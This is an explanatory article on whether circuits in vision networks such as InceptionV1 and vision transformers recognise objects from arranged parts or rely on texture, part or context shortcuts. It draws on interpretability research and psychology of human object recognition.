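# Do circuits found in vision models build objects from parts, or rely on shortcuts?

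## Image classifiers, features, circuits and shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "traffic light" or "mud turtle". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights by running labelled photographs through the network, often the 1.3 million in the ImageNet collection, and adjusting the weights until the network produces the right label more often. The procedure checks only the label, so two networks that agree on almost every photograph may compute their labels in quite different ways. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, try to find out how a given network does this.

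One of the best-known examples in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is a unit in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cars. It takes input from units that detect windows and wheels, and it responds more strongly when windows are in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels are in the lower part. A person asked to draw a car would put the parts in the same places. But photographs of cars also contain glossy paint, tarmac and other traffic, and a unit that responded to any of these would also respond to most photographs of cars. A response to car photographs alone therefore doesn't show whether the network recognises cars as people do or uses something that usually accompanies them.

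### From pixels to class scores

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a kernel, across that grid. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds the products and writes the total into a new grid. A kernel with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large total at vertical edges where a bright area on the left meets a dark one on the right. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that shifting the input shifts the output because the layer uses the same weights at every position.

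*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes the remaining steps. An operation called ReLU replaces every negative total with zero. Pooling layers shrink the grids by merging neighbouring values. Further convolutional layers combine the grids from the layer before, and the patterns they detect progress from edges and lines to more complex shapes. Finally, fully connected layers produce one raw score for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

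A unit is either a single neuron, which outputs a number, or one of these grids, also known as a channel, which outputs a map of numbers over the image. A block of weights connects two units in neighbouring layers, with one weight for each relative position. A convolutional network can therefore store where a wheel should be as well as whether there is one, and a researcher can see this by looking at the block.

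The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its output. It grows with depth, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the rule. A span of r positions in one layer depends on s × r + (k − s) positions in the layer before, where k is the width of the kernel and s is the stride, the number of positions the kernel moves at each step. Applying this formula layer by layer from a unit back to the image gives the width of its receptive field. Two layers with kernels 3 wide and a stride of 1 give a receptive field 5 pixels across; with a stride of 2 in the first layer, it is 7. The paper reports receptive fields of 195 pixels for AlexNet, an early network, and 483 for the later ResNet-50, while the whole input is commonly 224 pixels across. Pixels near the centre of the field have more influence because more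 paths lead from them to the unit, but the wiring of the last layers does not prevent the background from affecting a unit's output.

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. For example, an image 224 pixels on a side yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. It also includes one extra vector, called the class token, that isn't tied to any patch. The network computes the class scores from this token's final state.

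The patches then exchange information by attention. For each patch, an attention head computes how much weight to give every other patch, takes a weighted mix of their information, and adds the result to the patch's own vector. A second kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each vector separately and also adds its result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The paper is about language models, but the same arithmetic applies here, and it lets researchers split a network's final answer into the contributions of separate parts.

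Convolutional networks and vision transformers start from different assumptions about space. A convolutional layer can combine only neighbouring positions, so the network can relate distant parts of an object only after several layers. In a vision transformer, attention links all patches from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position vectors carry no information about two-dimensional layout when training begins, so the transformer has to learn from its training images how the patches are arranged. It may learn to compare a wheel with the window above it, or to classify the image without that comparison.

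### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the image that a unit, or a direction (a fixed weighting of several units' outputs), responds to. As a simple example, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in InceptionV1, units that each respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels in a particular orientation. When they rotated an image, one curve detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation began to respond.

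A circuit is a subset of a network's features or components, together with the connections between them, that carries out a given computation. The curve detectors, for example, take their input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in an earlier layer. The positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one in the same orientation are arranged along a curve, while early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights. In effect, the later unit responds when short pieces of curve line up, point by point, into a longer one. Someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what changing a weight will do, and Olah and colleagues base much of their argument on this.

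In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties that humans can understand, but decided against it because a network might discover something useful that its makers do not at first understand. They prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise treat only some of a network's concepts as interpretable to humans. Some cases fall in between. For example, InceptionV1 has units that respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Nobody expected these units, and they puzzled Olah and colleagues at first, but they make good sense as a way to find the edge of an object in front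 of a blurred background.

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle property and concluded that they do not, because images synthesised to excite the unit contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such units make circuits hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

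The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in a small network that was given five features to store in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

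Features in superposition interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each of its two neighbours. On the two directions further away it registers as a negative number, which ReLU removes. The error is tolerable as long as two features seldom occur together. It remains unclear whether superposition explains polysemantic units in large networks. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis, and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for every feature. Many researchers now look for features in directions across units, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

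### Three kinds of shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the locations.

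At least three rules would have fitted the training images: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test on more images of the same kind cannot tell these rules apart, because all three pass it. This is the usual way to test a classifier. It takes images that break the link between the cues, and later sections describe many of them. (A convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, by design. The architecture rules out some shortcuts and leaves others available.)

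For object recognition, three kinds of shortcut matter most.

**Texture** is a repeated local surface pattern, such as fur or brickwork, that does not depend on an object's outline. Geirhos and colleagues gave standard networks of the time a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and the networks classified it as an elephant.

A network that detects **a loose collection of parts**, or bag of parts, responds to which parts are present and ignores how they are arranged. Olah and colleagues raise the possibility that a network could detect dog heads this way, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. This works on ordinary photographs because eyes and snouts are nearly always in the right places. It would fail only on images whose parts had been rearranged.

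**Context** is evidence outside the object. Geirhos and colleagues report networks that failed to recognise cows on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Reliance on context is dangerous in medicine. A network for detecting pneumonia did well on X-rays from some hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and had learned how common pneumonia was in each.

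None of these cues is illegitimate in itself. Coat pattern is a sensible way to tell a leopard from a lion, and people also use context. They identify objects faster in expected surroundings, though missing context affects their answers much less than it affects a network's. A cue is a shortcut when the rule a network learned differs from the rule somebody intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on who is judging. Texture detectors and object detectors are also hard to tell apart in practice, because a unit for fur and a unit for dogs will respond to nearly the same photographs. Olah and colleagues complain that researchers lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

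### Two meanings of "human-like"

Researchers describe features and networks as human-like in two senses. They may mean that a person can understand the feature, or that the network uses it as a person would. For example, a network might rely on a unit that responds to grass to label cows. Anyone can understand that unit after seeing a few examples, but no one would identify a cow from grass alone. Another network might use an object's outline, much as people do, but spread that outline over dozens of polysemantic units that no one can decipher.

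There is some direct evidence that a network can be closer to human perception without having features that people find easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people understood the features of six vision transformers. The analysis included 377 participants, who either clicked where they thought a feature would respond in a new image or described the feature in their own words. Features were easier to understand in networks whose representations matched people's broad categories, but a finer-grained match with human perception made no detectable difference. That null result is weak because the study compared only six networks. Even a correlation of 0.80 between two measures of understanding just missed statistical significance. The study does show that measuring a network's closeness to human perception is no substitute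 for asking people whether they understand its features.

High accuracy doesn't show whether a model builds objects from parts or relies on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues warn against the "same strategy assumption", the unstated belief that whoever performs a task as well as a human must be doing it the same way. They give the example of laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, the image regions they relied on agreed less with those that matter to people.

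### A question of degree

A network can both recognize objects from their arranged parts and rely on shortcuts. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) supports earlier findings that networks perform better on familiar kinds of images when they use shape and texture together. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which cue determines the label when two cues conflict from how much accuracy a network loses when one of them is degraded. A network that labels an image by its texture may still represent shape in its middle layers.

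The mixture also varies between networks. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks relied mostly on texture when shape and texture conflicted, while networks trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) covers 25 vision networks on a different task, separating an object from its background. Most of them relied on shape, especially the larger ones, and disrupting the texture made little difference. A network could still use shape to separate an object from its background and texture to identify it.

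This variation limits how far any single finding about circuits generalizes. Olah and colleagues suspect that similar features form in many networks, and they found curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns simple features from the early layers. They reported no such comparison for units that respond to cars or dog heads.

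## How people see objects as arrangements of parts

Whether a network's car detector works like human vision depends partly on how people recognize objects, which psychologists disagree about. The main theories all give some role to the arrangement of an object's parts, but they differ on whether the brain represents the parts separately and then relates them, or stores something closer to a picture of the whole.

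### Where one part ends and the next begins

In *Parts of recognition*, Hoffman and Richards (1984) asked how a visual system could find an object's parts before identifying the object. They started from a geometrical fact called transversality. When two solid shapes push into each other, their surfaces almost always meet in a crease that points inwards, like the one where a candle enters a birthday cake. A visual system that divides shapes at these creases will usually divide them where one part joins another, even on an unfamiliar object.

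Many objects have no sharp creases, so Hoffman and Richards generalised the idea into the minima rule. Curvature counts as positive where an outline bulges outwards and as negative where it dips into the object. The rule puts a boundary at the most sharply curved point of each dip, where the negative curvature reaches a local minimum. On the profile of a face, these points separate the forehead, nose, upper lip, lower lip and chin.

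Their best evidence comes from ambiguous figures. In the face-goblet illusion, the same line can be the edge of a goblet or the profile of a face. When a viewer switches from the face to the goblet, the inside of the figure becomes the outside and every dip becomes a bulge. The boundaries given by the rule all move, and the viewer sees a base, a stem and a bowl instead of lips and a chin. A rule that cut at both dips and bulges would leave the boundaries where they were. The duck-rabbit drawing involves no such reversal, so its boundaries stay in place, and the part seen as the rabbit's ear becomes the duck's bill.

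In a small experiment, Hoffman and Richards also showed people a half-moon with an irregular edge and asked which of two other half-moons looked more like it. One had the same edge, but with inside and outside reversed. The other had a mirror image of the edge, with two of its parts swapped. Nearly everyone chose the mirror image, though the paper gives no counts. The result fits the minima rule, because only the mirror image keeps the same parts. It is weaker evidence that arrangement matters, because at a quick glance, swapping two parts affected people's choices less than changing the whole set of parts.

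Later work supported the rule. Xu and Singh (2002), in *Early computation of part structure*, timed people as they searched for an odd shape in a display. Among shapes divided at the minima, people quickly found one divided elsewhere, but they were slow at the reverse search. This asymmetry makes sense if people divide shapes at the minima automatically. But the rule gives points on an outline and doesn't specify which ones to join. Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman, in *Parsing silhouettes*, proposed that people prefer the shortest available cut.

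### Thirty-six simple volumes

Biederman's *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) also divided objects at deep concavities, but added a fixed set of part shapes, which he called geons. A geon is the volume that a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along a straight or curved axis. The cross-section has straight or curved edges and one of three degrees of symmetry. As it moves, it stays the same size, expands, or expands and then contracts. These options give 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 geons, including the brick, the cylinder and the cone.

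Biederman chose these attributes because they change little with viewpoint. A straight edge looks straight from nearly everywhere, and parallel edges usually look parallel, so the visual system can tell a brick from a cylinder without measuring any angle or length precisely. Hoffman and Richards had already objected to such vocabularies of basic shapes. They argued that cylinders describe an animal's limbs well but not a face or a shoe, and that a list long enough to cover everything would hardly count as a theory.

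In Biederman's account, people identify an object by its geons and the relations between them. A curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same handle across the top makes a pail. Cups and pails are unusual, though, because he also observed in informal demonstrations that changing one part or relation very rarely turns an object into a recognisable member of another category. Most sets of parts therefore belong to only one familiar object, which is another reason a bag-of-parts classifier would do well on everyday photographs.

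To test whether people need the parts to recognise an object, Biederman and Blickle removed pieces of line drawings. In one experiment they deleted the lines at the concavities where parts meet, so that the remaining lines seemed to continue across the joint and suggested the wrong parts. The median error rate was 100 per cent, and people could not recognise most of these objects even when they had five seconds to look. But the deletions also removed corners and created misleading symmetries, either of which might have caused the errors.

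In a separate experiment, Biederman and Blickle tested the role of corners. They took drawings of 18 objects and erased 25, 45 or 65 per cent of the lines, either at the corners or in the middle of the edges, without creating false continuations. When 65 per cent was erased and people saw the drawings for 100 milliseconds, they misnamed 54 per cent of those without corners and 31 per cent of those without mid-edges. Where the lines were erased made little difference to accuracy when people had more time or saw more of the drawing, and errors fell below 10 per cent at 750 milliseconds. Corners evidently help people identify an object quickly. This fits the theory that people use geons, but it would fit any other theory that relies on corners, and neither experiment moved a part to a new place.

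Texture has a minor role in the theory. When Biederman and Ju compared colour photographs with simple line drawings, people named the photographs 11 milliseconds faster but with an error rate 3.9 per cent higher. Colour didn't help even for objects with a characteristic colour, such as bananas. Biederman limits the claim to things with definite boundaries. He suspects that people identify sand, water and snow mainly by their surfaces, and that they need both shape and a patch of texture to identify a hairbrush. So even on this theory, people sometimes rely on texture.

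### Parts, or faces all of a piece

Parts can have parts of their own. Hoffman and Richards give the example of a nose on a face and a wart on the nose. The psychologist Stephen Palmer developed the idea of this hierarchy in 1977 and devised a test of which portions of a figure people treat as units. According to *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition* (Tanaka and Farah, 1993), Palmer asked people to divide abstract geometric patterns into their natural parts or to rate how good various parts were. He then showed fragments and asked whether they came from a given pattern. People could verify a natural part more easily than a fragment that cut across the natural divisions.

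Tanaka and Farah applied the same logic to faces. If the brain stores a nose as a separate unit, people should recognise it fairly well on its own. Twenty students learned the names of six ordinary faces and six scrambled ones, in which the nose, for example, always sat below and to the left of the mouth. They then chose between two noses ("Which is Larry's nose?") or between two whole faces that differed only in the nose ("Which is Larry?"). Both versions gave the same information for choosing, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

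The students chose correctly 62 per cent of the time when they saw part of an ordinary face alone and 73 per cent when they saw it in the face. With scrambled faces, they did better when they saw the part alone (71 per cent) than in the whole (64 per cent). Tanaka and Farah later compared faces with houses. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) report that accuracy was 65 per cent for a face part alone and 77 per cent for the part in its face, while for house parts it was 81 per cent alone and 79 per cent in the house. Tanaka and Farah concluded that people recognise faces more "holistically" than other things, dividing them less into eyes, nose and mouth.

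This conclusion has held up only in part. In *Importance of the Inverted Control in Measuring Holistic Face Processing*, 31 participants did better with whole faces than with parts, by 5.2 percentage points when the faces were upright and 6.5 points when they were upside down. Tanaka and Farah had found no such advantage for upside-down faces. *A featural account for own-face processing* notes that some other objects also produce the effect, although it is larger and more consistent for faces.

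People might also do better with whole faces because they studied whole faces. *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory* (Leong, Ismail and Estudillo, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who had learned isolated parts recognised them less well inside a face. But familiarity with the format can't fully explain the advantage, because Tanaka and Farah's students had also studied the scrambled faces whole. Leong and colleagues gave 202 people three standard tests of holistic perception. The part-whole effect grouped with the drop in performance when faces are turned upside down, and both were related to memory for faces. Results from the third test, which measures how much the bottom half of one face interferes with judging the top half of another, formed a separate group, so "holistic" seems to cover at least two abilities.

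### The forest before the trees

In *Forest Before Trees*, Navon (1977) proposed that people perceive the overall layout of a scene before its details. He showed 14 participants large letters made up of small ones, such as an H made of S's. Each figure appeared for 40 milliseconds, and participants identified either the large letter or the small ones.

People shown a large letter made of small ones named the large letter in 471 milliseconds when the small letters matched it and 477 when they conflicted, a difference that could easily be chance. A conflicting large letter raised the time to name the small letters from 581 to 664 milliseconds, so people could ignore the small letters but not the large one. In another experiment, people compared two briefly shown patterns of squares and detected 80 per cent of changes to the overall layout but 54 per cent of changes within its clusters. They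 did well with the small clusters when these appeared by themselves, so size alone did not explain the difference.

Any small shapes in the same places would make the same large H in Navon's figures, so the small letters are not parts of the H in the way that wheels are parts of a car. His results are therefore not clear evidence against recognition by parts. Kimchi and Palmer (1982) found that people see a few large elements as parts of a figure but many small ones as its texture. Kimchi (1992) separates global properties, which belong to the upper level of a figure, from holistic properties, which depend on relations between its parts, and warns against inferring one from the other. Navon left open how his levels apply to ordinary scenes. His experiments do show that people find it hard to ignore overall shape, which matters for comparisons with networks that classify by texture.

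### Stored views

View-based theories instead propose that people remember how an object looked from several viewpoints and match what they see to the nearest of these views. These theories don't require a description of the object that holds from every angle. A remembered view could include a car's wheels and windows in the right places without any separate unit for "wheel".

People take longer to name an object the further it is turned from upright, and they recognise most objects best from a three-quarter front view. Biederman explained both findings in terms of parts, saying that an awkward angle hides or foreshortens them and that turning an object over disturbs relations between them, such as "on top of". He also cited in support experiments by Bartram, in which people who had already seen a picture of an object named a new view of it as quickly as the original picture. But he was inclined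 to accept that people have access to representations of familiar objects from many viewpoints, which makes the two accounts more alike.

Biederman (2001), in *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects*, still maintained that geons and their relations let people recognise even new objects after a rotation in depth. Singh and Hoffman (2001), in *Part-Based Representations of Visual Shape and Implications for Visual Cognition*, argue that recognition can depend on viewpoint and still use parts, and that each remembered view could itself consist of parts arranged in two dimensions. Anyone who calls a network's car detector "human-like" therefore has to say which of these accounts it resembles.

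### What an explicit hierarchy would require of a network

A network uses the same units and weights for every image, but the tree of parts changes from one image to the next. For example, a face in profile shows only one eye, and a hand may cover the mouth. To represent the tree explicitly, a network would have to determine for each image which regions form a part, which parts belong to which whole, and how they relate.

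*Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* (Modi and Rawat, 2026) describes two ways to represent which parts belong to which wholes. The first places parts in one layer and wholes in the next, and uses attention weights to indicate which whole each part belongs to. With N parts and N wholes, there are N² possible pairings. Errors also build up from layer to layer, and the vectors for different wholes tend to become identical in the higher layers.

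The other way comes from GLOM, a design that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2021. GLOM keeps several vectors for every location in the image, one for each level of the hierarchy. All the locations on a nose should settle on the same vector at the level of parts. At the level above, they should share a vector with the locations on the mouth, because both belong to one face. Each group of locations that share a vector is an "island of agreement". These islands are the nodes of the tree, and they can form anywhere in the image.

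Modi and Rawat's successor to GLOM adds a way to tie a part to its whole by fixing the angle between their vectors, which they call a canonical lock. Both vectors may rotate as long as this angle stays the same. If the vectors for a lip and a face are locked at 30 degrees, they are still 30 degrees apart after both have rotated. If the vectors for all the parts and the whole coincide, there is no angle left to represent the relation and the hierarchy is lost.

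Ordinary training labels do not specify these angles, and Modi and Rawat ask whether standard training could establish many locks at once. They leave their measurements to a later paper, so for now the locks are a proposal about what a network would need. They do report that they were wrong to assume, when building their earlier system, that the inner layers of a transformer naturally encode part-whole hierarchies.

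This is a much higher standard than the car unit in InceptionV1 has to meet. The positions of its weights are enough for it to detect a car, so it doesn't need to record which wheel belongs to which car. In a photograph of two overlapping cars, it could respond to the windows of one and the wheels of the other. A network can therefore be sensitive to how parts are arranged without having an explicit hierarchy.

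### Should networks and brains converge?

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) disputes the popular Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on the same features because they all represent the same world. If every capable visual system did eventually converge, better networks would become human-like without anyone having to check. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the part of the world that a particular organism can sense and act on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet but not red, which serves them well among flowers. Bosch and colleagues extend the term to networks, whose Umwelt depends on their architecture, training images and objective. They expect two systems to share features only where such constraints overlap.

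Bosch and colleagues mainly argue that the remaining differences between systems follow a pattern. If all systems were approaching one ideal representation, their departures from it should look like random error. Standard image classifiers lean towards texture, while people lean towards shape, and higher accuracy has not reliably made networks more like brains. Bosch and colleagues accept that some features may be very widely shared. For instance, people, mice and many networks all have detectors for oriented edges, which encode natural images efficiently.

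A systematic difference doesn't quite refute convergence, because systems with the same gaps in their training could make the same mistakes on the way to a common solution. Language-guided networks' greater reliance on shape fits either view. It could be progress towards that common solution, or Bosch and colleagues could attribute it to a change in training that happens to suit human categories. Both sides would expect edge detectors in almost any good network, but that doesn't settle how a particular network builds its representation of a car.

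### Predictions for four altered images

Altered images can help show whether a circuit builds objects from parts or relies on shortcuts. Suppose a unit responds strongly to ordinary photographs of cars, and a researcher changes one thing in them at a time. The table shows the response to expect if the unit relied on a single kind of evidence.

| What the unit relies on | Car on a plain background | Parts rearranged, background kept | Texture replaced, shape and background kept | Car erased, background kept |
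|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-whole: parts in the right places | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Bag of parts: parts in any places | Strong | Strong | Strong, if the parts remain recognisable | Weak |
| Texture: the car's surface pattern | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Context: the surroundings | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |

No single column separates all four hypotheses. Rearranging the parts distinguishes a part-whole unit from a bag-of-parts unit, which responds to the parts in any arrangement. A texture unit would also keep responding, because the paint and glass are still there, so replacing the texture is needed to distinguish it from the bag-of-parts unit. Showing the car on a plain background and erasing the car from the scene identify a unit that depends on context.

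The predictions also assume that each alteration changes only what it is meant to change, which is hard to achieve. Cutting up a photograph creates new edges and may split a wheel. Painting a car with elephant skin may hide the door handles and headlights, so a unit that needs those parts would stop responding for a reason unrelated to texture. Erasing a car can leave a car-shaped hole. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by building pictures of two different objects from the same 16 patches.

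Mixed results are probably common. A unit might lose a third of its response when the parts move and another third when the road disappears, which would mean that it uses both configuration and context. Measuring how much each change reduces the response is therefore more informative than sorting units into four categories. The network as a whole may also behave differently from any one unit, because other units can supply the missing evidence.

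A unit's responses could match the top row perfectly whether it compares the image with a stored view of a whole car or first detects wheels and windows and then checks their positions. Tanaka and Farah distinguished these possibilities in people by showing a part on its own. In a network, a researcher can also trace the unit's inputs to see whether any of them detect wheels.

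## The hand-traced car and dog-head circuits

Olah and colleagues traced circuits in InceptionV1 by hand, one connection at a time, and described those for curves, dogs' heads and cars in some detail. The evidence for the curve circuit is much more thorough than for the other two, so it gives a standard to judge them by, even though a curve is not an object.

### How a grid of weights stores a position

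The weights connecting two units form a small grid, often 5 by 5. If the earlier unit detects wheels, a large positive weight in the bottom row means that a wheel low in the later unit's field raises that unit's response, and a negative weight in the top row means that a wheel near the top lowers it. If all the weights are equal, a wheel has the same effect anywhere in the field.

A grid is hard to interpret without knowing what the earlier unit responds to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) therefore show each grid beside a feature visualization of the earlier unit, an image made by adjusting pixels until the unit responds strongly. They compare these images to the names a programmer gives variables while working out what an unfamiliar program does. A reader who misjudges what the unit responds to will also misread the grid.

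Many connections in InceptionV1 run through a bottleneck, a layer that reduces the number of channels before the 5 by 5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights and show the product as a single grid, ignoring the ReLU between them. This usually makes the structure clearer, but Voss and colleagues give a case in which multiplying weights across layers misleads. Some units in InceptionV1 detect object boundaries, and fine texture detected two layers earlier excites them in some settings and inhibits them in others. These effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so fine texture appears to have no influence.

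### Curves from shorter curves

The best-studied curve detectors are ten units in a layer called mixed3b. Their positive weights from early curve detectors follow an arc. If an early detector is tilted slightly relative to the mixed3b detector, its weights are often larger on the side of the arc where the two line up better.

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared four curve detectors 90 degrees apart and found nearly the same pattern of weights in each, rotated to match the curve. They picked these four because their weights were clean and their spacing was even, so the diagrams show the circuit at its tidiest.

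A curve detector in the layer before mixed3b also responds weakly to curves that face the opposite way, but the detectors in mixed3b do not. Negative weights between opposite orientations would produce this difference.

### Dogs that face left and dogs that face right

ImageNet includes about a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for dogs and their parts. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dogs' heads across four layers. The circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. At each step, units in one pathway have negative weights to units in the other, which sharpens the difference between them. At the end, both pathways feed units that respond to a head facing either way.

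Position matters at several points in the circuit. Two units respond to a head with a neck, and each takes input from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the merging step, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up in the same place for both. Detecting the parts regardless of their arrangement would have been simpler, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads.

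"Zoom In" also briefly mentions that eyes, fur and snouts influence the later head detectors through more direct routes that bypass both pathways. These routes affect how much the circuit depends on the arrangement of the parts. A unit at the end of the circuit could receive positioned evidence from the two pathways and unpositioned evidence from the direct routes, so a scrambled head would still excite it to some extent. The paper doesn't report how much each route contributes.

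### Windows above wheels

The car unit is in a later layer, mixed4c. Its diagram shows inputs from window, wheel and car-body units in the previous layer. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the circuit depends on inhibition as well as excitation. Windows above and wheels below excite the unit, while windows below and wheels above inhibit it.

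Voss and colleagues studied the same unit using all its incoming weights, rather than a few chosen inputs. For each position of the grid, they synthesised an image from the combination of weights there. The resulting mosaic shows windows broadly above wheels. This is useful evidence because the pattern can't be a product of which three connections somebody chose to draw. However, if the weights at one position favour two quite different features, a single synthesised image will not show both properly.

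In the layer after mixed4c, the network spreads the car feature over a number of units that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than building another unit just for cars. Olah and colleagues take this as an example of superposition, which works here because cars and dogs seldom appear together.

The car unit in mixed4c may respond much less when the wheels are in the wrong place, but the score for "sports car" is computed in later layers. Those layers carry the car signal together with signals about dogs, and they may also use evidence that didn't pass through this unit. We therefore can't tell from the mixed4c weights alone how much a misplaced wheel would change the final label.

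### Two invented car units

A small example with invented numbers shows what position-dependent weights can do. Suppose each grid has three positions: top, middle and bottom. A window detector and a wheel detector each output 1 where they find their part and 0 elsewhere. One car unit has weights that depend on position, and the other has the same weight everywhere. The upright car has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and the altered car has them swapped.

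| Car unit | Weights for windows (top, middle, bottom) | Weights for wheels (top, middle, bottom) | Upright car | Wheels on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-dependent | 2, 0, −2 | −2, 0, 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | −2 − 2 = −4, which ReLU turns into 0 |
| Uniform | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Only the first unit responds to how the parts are arranged. This difference is clearly visible in the weights, but it would not show up in the units' responses to ordinary photographs.

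Even the first unit doesn't require both wheels and windows. It adds up separate checks on each part without comparing the two directly, so windows at the top with no wheels still give 2, half the full response. Adding a constant of −3 to the total would make the unit require both parts.

A convolutional unit also applies its weights at every position in the image. When the grid is centred further down on the altered car, the windows fall in its top row, the wheels fall outside it, and the response is 2. The unit's largest response across the image therefore drops from 4 to 2, and an experimenter who recorded only this maximum would see a weaker response to the altered car rather than no response.

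The negative weights matter in crowded images. Suppose there are windows and wheels at both the top and the bottom, as there might be halfway between two cars on a transporter. The position-dependent unit gives 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0, but without its negative weights it would give 4.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about real units in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so an inhibiting input changes the output only when something else is exciting the unit. They looked for images that strongly excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. For one unit, a mixed3b curve detector, some of these images had a curve of the right orientation in one place and a curve of the wrong orientation in another, which is easy to interpret. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same spot.

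Negative weights are harder to interpret because superposition can produce them too. If unrelated features share units, one of them may excite a detector by accident, and a negative weight may only cancel that error. So a negative weight from a wheel unit does not prove that the car unit responds to the wheels' position. But the car unit's weights change sign from top to bottom, which error correction alone would not obviously produce.

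### Seven kinds of evidence

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves, and suggest using the same kinds of argument to study other features. The table lists what each argument showed for curves and whether the researchers and their collaborators describe the same test for dogs' heads or cars.

| Evidence | Curve detectors | Dogs' heads | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
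| Feature visualization | Images synthesised to excite the unit contain curves | Done | Done |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that excite the unit strongly contain curves of the right orientation | Done | Not described |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite the unit; straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly | Suggested, with a 3D model of a dog's head | Not described |
| Joint tuning | When a photograph turns, one detector fades and the next takes over | Not described | Not described |
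| Feature implementation | The incoming weights amount to a method for detecting curves | Done | Done |
| Feature use | Later units for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors | Done, up to the units that respond to both directions | Partly: the next layer mixes cars with dogs |
| Handwritten circuit | A network with weights set by hand responds in much the same way | Not described | Not described |

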